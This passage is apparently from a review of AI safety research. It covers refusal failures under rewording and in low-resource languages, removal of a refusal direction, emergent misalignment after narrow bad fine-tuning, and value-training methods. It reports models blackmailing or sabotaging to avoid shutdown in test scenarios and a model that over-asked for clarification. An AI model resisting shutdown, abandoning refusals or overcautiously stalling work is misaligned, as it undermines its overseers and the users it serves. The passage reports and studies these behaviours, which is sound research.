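| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe in at least one of five versions | Harmless, newly refused |
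|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

If a model's answers vary at random, five tries will produce more failures than one. To check whether this explained the new failures, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times with the randomness setting at zero. In the two models they tested, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, so the new failures came from the rewording. Rewording also changed some answers from unsafe to safe, which suggests general instability more than a steady weakening of safety.

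The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Klerings and colleagues changed only the grammar, allowed ten attempts and tested open models. Zhou and colleagues made one attempt per version, and three of their four altered versions came from the same Chinese translation system. The fourth did restructure the sentences and did not significantly increase unsafe answers in any model. But it preserved the harmful intent only 82 percent of the time, so some of its requests had become milder. The commercial models may have had more varied safety training. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so neither study measures how sensitive those are.

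Both results suggest that these models don't refuse on the basis of meaning alone. A systematic weakness, like the one Klerings and colleagues found, is easier to repair than unpredictable variation because developers can add the missing forms to the training data. A model that refuses one wording of a request may comply with another, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing a single version reveals only about half of the unsafe behaviour found by testing all five.

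### Refusal in other languages

Models seem to use the same refusal direction across languages, as they do many grammatical features. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. When they removed the English refusal direction, compliance with harmful requests rose in every language, across several families of models. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance to around 90 percent or more in the other languages where the models normally refused, and the directions were roughly parallel.

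On this evidence, Wang and colleagues called the refusal direction universal across safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. The claim doesn't cover Yoruba, the only language in the set with very few digital resources, because the models already complied with most harmful requests in that language.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with before and after each language's direction was removed.

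| Language of the requests | Before | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | 93% | 6% | 33% |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 96% | 44% | 72% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 92% |

The high numbers in the last two rows are misleading, because compliance was already high before the intervention. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining refusal each removal eliminated:

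effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction eliminated about 89 percent of refusals in Tajik, raising compliance from 92 to 99.1 percent. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably control refusal in any language. The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63 percent of refusals in Belarusian and 30 percent in English.

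The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be weak because the model rarely refuses in those languages, not because it has a separate refusal mechanism for them. The method finds the refusal direction by comparing requests the model should refuse with requests it should answer, so it captures little refusal if the model answers most of both. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik, so the mechanism was available but the original requests had not activated it enough.

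Measurements of internal states in four African languages point the same way. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated the difference between harmful and safe requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

retained = r(English) · r(other language) / r(English) · r(English)

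In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the result was below 10 percent for almost every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them on to the safety mechanism. Their main evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful requests had nearly identical directions within each language. But the researchers subtracted the same set of safe requests from both, so the similarity could come from anything that distinguishes the two harmful sets from the safe one, such as topic or phrasing. They also did not measure whether the models refused.

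Ivanova's results suggest that the problem may start earlier in languages the model handles poorly, because its representation of harm is itself too weak. In the layer used to find the refusal direction, harmful and harmless requests formed much less distinct groups in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, with separation scores of 0.05 and 0.07 compared with 0.36. Wang and colleagues had also found poor separation outside English. By contrast, changing the grammar of an English request left the representation of harm largely intact but weakened its connection to refusal. More varied safety examples could repair that connection, but fixing a weak representation probably also requires the model to learn the language better.

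## Fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can teach a model something narrower than its developers intended. If all its safety training examples have the same grammatical form, the model refuses much less reliably when the grammar changes. But fine-tuning on bad behaviour can change a model far more broadly than the examples seem to warrant.

If models learned only surface patterns, fine-tuning on insecure code should change how a model writes code and little else. A question about boredom shares almost no wording with the code, so the model's answer to it should stay the same. A broad change suggests that the model represents the code and the unrelated answers as having something in common. In the reversal curse, by contrast, similar training doesn't make even a single fact usable in both directions.

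### Insecure code, with and without an excuse

Betley and colleagues reported the first clear case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6 percent on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

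The key control used nearly the same flawed code, but the user wanted it for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The implied intent also differed, since one assistant harms an unsuspecting user and the other helps a teacher. The wording of the requests differed too, but it is hard to see why that alone would affect a model's opinion of dictators.

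The same thing happens with data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

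Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may use a representation the model already has.

### The "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions and added each one to the original model. They then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

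The strongest of these features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is the kind of character or author a model represents when it produces text. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

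Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, some of them unpleasant. Strengthening an unpleasant one makes bad car advice more probable, which lowers the training loss. The same persona is associated with crime and cruelty, so these become more probable too. Consistent with this explanation, some of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

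Training on good behaviour in one area can also reduce misalignment learned in another. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, a model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5 percent of the time. But it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code, so the coding habit was partly separate from the broader misalignment.

### Removing the persona during training

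Wang and colleagues chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead fixed the candidate directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference between the internal states reflects the prompt's description of the speaker.

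For each of four fields, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions, which together form a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Directions for writing style overlapped more across fields (0.80), but the shared persona directions overlapped little with the style directions (0.18).

Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added them to the original model.

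| Treatment of the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of equal size caused no misalignment. This is strong evidence that the model had a structure that could produce broad misalignment before the harmful training began. That structure could have come from pretraining or from Qwen's earlier fine-tuning as an assistant.

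Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 90 percent to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed something specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to portray a bad character. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment, so a trained model may have other ways to express it.

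### Two explanations of the breadth

Nadaf gives two explanations for why the effect is so broad. In the inference account, bad examples are evidence about their author, so fine-tuning on them changes the model's representation of who is writing, and that representation affects text on every subject. In the by-product account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

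The accounts differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more fields. Bad advice about medicine alone could come from someone ignorant of medicine, while bad advice in four fields suggests a generally reckless author. The inference account therefore predicts that training on a mixture of fields will have more effect than the combined effects of training on each field separately. Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of four fields and, for comparison, added the weight changes from four models trained on one field each.

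The mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128.2, compared with 115.6 for the combined changes, which favours the inference account. But an equally varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the rise is specific to bad data. The rest occurs with any fine-tuning, as the by-product account would predict.

Even that tenth is uncertain, because it was smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance, and the advantage over the combined changes reversed when the measure also included the probability of good answers. When a judge model rated the answers themselves, misalignment was not reliably more common after training on four fields than on one.

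Another test repeated the security-course control, in which the same insecure code is given an educational purpose. The first training step on the version without that purpose pushed Qwen toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version, by about 7 percent of the effect the two shared. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those trained on the version without it. The result of Betley and colleagues' key control therefore did not reproduce in the behaviour of this smaller model.

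The by-product account is less able to explain broad changes that involve no training. For *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless facts about Adolf Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. No weights had changed, so the breadth of the effect must have come from how the model already represented people.

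Betley and colleagues describe a similar effect of fine-tuning in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). After they trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, it behaved more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Old bird names are harmless, so a loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models that acquired a broad political ideology after their developers deliberately trained them on a single narrow stance.

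Inference about the author therefore probably explains part of the breadth, on top of a large general effect of fine-tuning.

### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and leave everything else unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares this narrow solution with a general one, in which the model behaves badly in other areas too. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that the general solution was much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability.

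A toy calculation shows how efficiency could favour the general solution. Let the tendency to give bad medical advice be

s = k × p + m

Here p is the strength of a reckless persona, k is how strongly that persona already influences answers, and m is a setting that affects only medical answers. A training step of size η raises p by ηk and m by η, because training changes each number in proportion to its effect on s. The tendency s then rises by

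η(k² + 1)

of which ηk² comes from the persona. If k is 3, the persona accounts for 90 percent of the rise, and advice in any other field that depends equally on the persona gets worse by the same amount. If k is 0, the lesson stays narrow. This also suggests why the two accounts are hard to separate. Ordinary optimisation does all the work, but the breadth depends on a representation of the author that was already there. "Inference" in this sense doesn't require the model to reason about who it is.

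Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None led to clearly better answers on other subjects at a similar training loss.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the narrow lesson and its spread in five models. For training on bad medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself (DIY) questions, it is

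Φ⁻¹(unsafe DIY answers) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe medical answers)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are constants. The results for all five models lay close to a single line. Shorter training, lower learning rates and standard penalties on large weights mostly moved a model down the line, so they limited the spread mainly by weakening the medical lesson.

The slope β did depend on which layers they trained. It was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50 to 84 percent and unsafe DIY answers started at 30 percent, the DIY figure would rise to 54 percent with the steeper slope and 44 percent with the shallower one. So narrower solutions exist, though training only the last three layers produced one that was only somewhat narrower. Excessive flattery, the other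 behaviour they tested, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

What a model has already learned also affects how broadly fine-tuning changes its behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more from tasks the model had previously learned well than from harder ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of fine-tuning broadened the effects of a later one, even when the two taught different behaviours. The choice of pretraining data may matter too. In a small experiment, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) continued pretraining a partly trained OLMo model on texts selected to encourage either generalisation or pattern matching. The model's behaviour on one test moved in the intended direction each time, but that test did not measure misalignment.

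### Uneven effects

The misalignment is broad, but Zhang and colleagues found that it varies widely between questions. They could predict 20 to 50 percent of this variation from the model's internal states before the harmful fine-tuning.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, connect the differences to the training data. They measured how far each model's internal state for a test question, before fine-tuning, was from its average state for the training questions. The further away a question was, the less misaligned the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged over groups of questions and reported the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look stronger. But the correlation was close to zero (−0.07) for the original models' answers, so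 the relationship seems to come from the training.

The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. If the models had learned only from what the examples meant, the format should have made little difference.

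They also question whether misalignment has a single internal direction. In the open model Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Nadaf had found a similarity of 0.90 between three misaligned models, but all three had been trained on advice. The two results are compatible if models trained on data in similar formats change in similar ways.

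Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The prompted models' misalignment did not, on average, decline with distance from the fine-tuning data, so the researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning produces a general evil persona. But results varied widely between models. Misalignment declined with distance in prompted Olmo much as it did in fine-tuned Olmo (correlations of −0.66 and −0.65), while in prompted Gemma it rose (+0.69). A persona could also be more active on questions that resemble the training data, so a decline with distance doesn't rule one out.

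Some of the reported misalignment may come from the way researchers measure it. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, the standard evaluation finds the effect even in small models fine-tuned on harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that scores can change substantially with the choice of judge, and proposes a benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples.

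Most of these doubts concern open models well behind the best models of late 2026. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, argues in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones.

### A concept of badness or a familiar character

The broad change could come from a general concept of badness, or from a type of character that is common in the pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found evidence for the second possibility. They identified features that cause misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. These included many stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic or mocking opinion pieces.

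The models' pretraining data is not public, so this shows what the features respond to but not which texts created them. The features also differed. One in Gemma 2 made the model write that the whole world should worship it, while another made it write that strict gender roles must be followed.

Fine-tuning on the web documents mostly made the models incoherent, even after the researchers had turned the documents into answers. Question-and-answer pairs that another AI model wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to 10.4 percent of Gemma 3's answers, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents under the same conditions. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues did produce broad misalignment with human writing, using unpopular answers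 from a chemistry forum. Popular answers from the same forum also had some effect, so bad content was not the only cause.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of helping shoppers cheat a self-checkout machine. The two readings predict different side effects:

| Behaviour after fine-tuning | Concept of badness | Familiar character, such as a film crook |
|---|---|---|
| Betraying a friend | More common | More common only if such crooks are disloyal |
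| Harmless habits, such as slang and boasting | Unchanged | More common |
| Wrongs that rarely appear in stories, such as leaving a co-author off a paper | More common | Little change |
| Effect of a polite, apologetic tone in the examples | Small | Large, because the tone suggests another character |

Some results fit the right-hand column better. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give satirical answers and recommend illegal acts than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. A single concept of badness would not by itself produce these differences. The bird-name result is further evidence that models can pick up a whole character from a harmless trait, though it doesn't prove that emergent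 misalignment works the same way.

Other results are ambiguous. Fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. This could be because the answers suggest a contrary character, or because models represent good and bad in partly the same way for morality and other norms, as Liga and colleagues found, so that training on bad taste also affects how they represent bad conduct.

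Nadaf's directions don't settle the question either, because a reckless speaker is both a type of character and a bad adviser. A cleaner experiment would derive one set of directions from good and bad acts described by the same neutral narrator, and another from contrasting characters who say equally harmless things. Removing each set during fine-tuning would show which one the broad misalignment depends on.

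For now, the evidence favours the view that the model draws on a mixture of familiar characters rather than a single concept of badness. These characters are still more abstract than surface patterns, because they affect answers on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. But the behaviour they cover depends on the stories people tell about villains, so a model that had learned to avoid acting like a villain might still do something wrong that no villain is known for.

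## Training intended values with examples, reasons and documents

Developers who try to train good values face a similar uncertainty, because a set of good examples can fit several values or just a narrow habit. More examples of the same sort don't show which of these the model has learned if they all fit the new examples equally well.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Many developers write a model specification, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how they want a model to behave, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) argues that such conversations often don't determine which value the model is meant to learn, and demonstrates this with an example about cheese.

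In the researchers' training conversations, the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it favours affordable things, because it favours American ones, or for no reason beyond the cheeses themselves. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They generated documents discussing each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They call this stage, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, model spec midtraining.

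Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on the cheese conversations. The copy trained on documents about affordability came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on documents about American culture endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must account for the difference, but copies trained on them and then given only general assistant training, without the cheese conversations, generalised less well.

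A toy calculation shows how each part could contribute. Treat every possible value as a hypothesis about the assistant, and let the examples change its probability by Bayes' rule:

P(value | examples) ∝ P(examples | value) × P(value)

Suppose the documents about affordability have made the model ten times as likely to value affordability as to like American things, and it then trains on ten cheese choices.

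| What the assistant values | Probability before the choices | Chance of producing all ten choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 20% | 1 | 91% |
| American culture | 2% | 1 | 9% |
| Neither, so it picks at random | 78% | 1/1,024 | under 1% |

The examples nearly rule out an assistant that picks at random, but they don't change the ten-to-one ratio between the two values that the documents set. Training a network isn't literally Bayesian updating. The table also leaves out an assistant that cares only about cheese, which the examples can't rule out either.

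The experiment is good evidence that even a small model can extend a value from cheese to transport, so it must have a fairly general concept of affordability. But the copy that learned to favour American things also generalised after training on the same conversations. A developer who intended only one of these values could not use broad generalisation to tell which one the model had learned.

### From conversations to an agent's conduct

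Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a safety problem in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges in which the model had no tools and did not discover that it might be replaced.

The specification for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The comparison method used only examples, but these included written reasoning about the specification. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

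| Model | No added training | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the results in the last column. Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also worked better than training only on examples with it, so the models didn't need to copy written reasoning.

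The advantage shrank when there were many more examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With documents, the models needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many examples to reach similar results. But with 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without documents, so the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods. Midtraining may therefore mostly reduce the number of examples needed, or it may teach something that a harder test would reveal. The specification was also about self-preservation, which the test measures, so the models faced a new format more than a new moral problem.

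Another experiment compared two ways of extending a five-rule specification. One version added the reasons for each rule, and the other added detailed subrules of about the same total length, so extra text could not explain any advantage of the reasons. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Reasons did more than subrules to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety policy to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20 percent with bare rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent with bare rules to 2 percent with subrules and 0 percent with reasons.

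### Examples with reasons

Anthropic had seen the same problem in its commercial models. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. The main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

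They first tried the most direct remedy. They generated scenarios much like the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant never took the harmful option. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses to such scenarios with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training the model on the responses. In these responses, the assistant still declined the harmful option every time, but it more often explained its choice in terms of ethics and values. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent. With 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1 percent.

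In a different kind of example, the "difficult advice" conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools, yet 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as the set 28 times larger.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than before training, so conversations about dilemmas were not enough by themselves. The revision may have changed what the assistant advised as well as the reasons it gave, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The comparison between 15 and 3 percent comes closer, because the assistant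 declined the harmful option in both sets.

Training close to the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the experimental models' results on a broader automated audit. Among these models, the one trained on difficult advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from those scenarios, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

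### What good behaviour was tied to

Kutasov and colleagues traced the original failure mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were chats in which the assistant had no tools. These examples were consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in a chat", and the model's behavior as an agent suggests it learned something closer to the narrower lesson.

One experiment tested this by taking existing safety exercises, keeping the users' messages the same, and adding more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios. If it had already learned the general lesson, irrelevant tools should have made no difference.

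Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats an unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. Consistent with this, training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not written about blackmail or the test scenarios. The name could be a surface cue, or it could evoke a character with general values. Either way, the values that safety training had strengthened did not fully apply to an AI with a different name.

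A model can also make the opposite error and learn a habit that applies too widely. In a project published in June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on desirable traits, including asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". The examples had shown the behaviour only where it was appropriate, so "always ask" fit them as well as "ask when the request is unclear".

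Training examples can also contain a surface habit that contributes little to the value they teach. Many of the DeepMind team's examples opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this would encourage the model to confirm delusions. When they retrained without those examples, the share of responses with such openings fell from 26 to 20 percent, but the model was about as good at not confirming delusions as before. Both models did much better on this than one with no added examples, so the improvement didn't depend much on that style of opening.

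### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

Documents can teach a model what its developer wants without changing how it behaves, so Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models were memorising Anthropic's constitution or internalising it. They trained models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. They asked each model factual questions about the constitution and open-ended questions about its values, and tested it in the blackmail scenario.

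Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give answers closer to it and to blackmail less. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the constitution doesn't discuss the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models were internalising the content to some extent. The fall in blackmail rules out pure memorisation. The correlation between recall and behaviour is weaker evidence, because training on more documents could improve both without the models using the facts they recall to decide how to act.

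Another comparison suggests that the models had not fully internalised Claude's values. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap remained after the researchers added good examples of answers about values, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. A model can evidently learn a good deal about Claude's values without fully adopting them. The reversal experiments found a similar limit with facts. A model could store a fact and still fail to use it when asked about it in the reverse direction.

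The DeepMind team also found that its first models trained on documents could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final version, documents were much better than example conversations at teaching models to state these traits. The conversations improved behaviour on all four of the team's main safety tests, while documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations.

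OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another on similar texts in which they behave badly. A third copy did not get this training. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

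The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. In one test, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. The three copies did not differ significantly when averaged over the agent tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

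This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, who also found documents insufficient without matching examples. Their documents explained a specification for the model itself, while OpenAI's described other AIs in fictional situations. The contrast with Anthropic's stories is harder to explain, since those helped even when followed only by general chat training. The later training may matter, because Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement lasted by applying reinforcement learning on harmlessness exercises, whereas OpenAI used mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems.

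Timing may also matter. OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which argues that tendencies acquired early may be difficult to overwrite, because pretraining accounts for most of a model's data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on a constitution from the start of pretraining with models trained on it only in midtraining. The models that started early made better choices on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, and ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The others prioritized learning and creativity, and midtraining had little effect. The models were fairly small and chose between described actions, which is a weaker test than letting an agent act.

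### How training one value shifts the others

The experiments so far test whether a model learns the value its developer chose, but training one value may also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, using two training methods, and tested each fine-tuned model on all 66. There was too little public data for some values, so their main analysis covers training on 49 of the 66.

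The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how well a model follows a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is how well it follows the value afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the value became stronger

G = (a′ − a) / a if it became weaker

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.7. G is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, G is −0.25. The results form a table of 49 rows and 66 columns for each model and training method.

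Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these tables without using the training results. To test whether training on a value mostly affects values with similar definitions, they used a separate language model to score how similar the definitions were. The correlation between that similarity and G was only 0.05. The predictions were much better when the same model compared examples of responses that support or oppose each value, which shows that it could compare texts reasonably well.

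The best predictions came from the models' internal states. One method adapts the technique that earlier studies used for refusal, calculating a direction for each value from responses that support or oppose it. The similarity between these directions correlated with G at up to 0.45. Liu and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for any such measure is 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same whichever comes first, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. Internal states therefore predict a good part of G but leave much of it unexplained.

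Values in these models seem to belong together when they lead to similar responses, regardless of whether their definitions are similar. A careful answer often both admits uncertainty and checks a calculation, so training on either value could strengthen the other, even though "admitting uncertainty" and "checking a calculation" have little wording in common. "Respecting privacy" and "respecting opinions" are worded similarly but usually call for different responses. A separate language model compared the definitions, so the low score for definitions doesn't mean that the models misunderstand the words.

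Liu and colleagues grouped 266 values by their internal representations in one model and found four clusters: supportive relationships with users, rigorous work, the long-term welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. Objectivity fell under rigorous work and truth-seeking under integrity, though their definitions might suggest grouping them together. On average, the clusters matched the measured effects of training better than two existing classifications of values did, including in models not used to form them.

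The arrangement of values was also similar across models. The researchers calculated how similar every value was to every other for each combination of model and training method, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between these sets of similarities. Values that are close together in one model therefore tend to be close together in another, but this doesn't show that one model's directions would work in the other. The comparison covers only two model families, and even a perfect match would not show that the shared arrangement is the one a developer wants.

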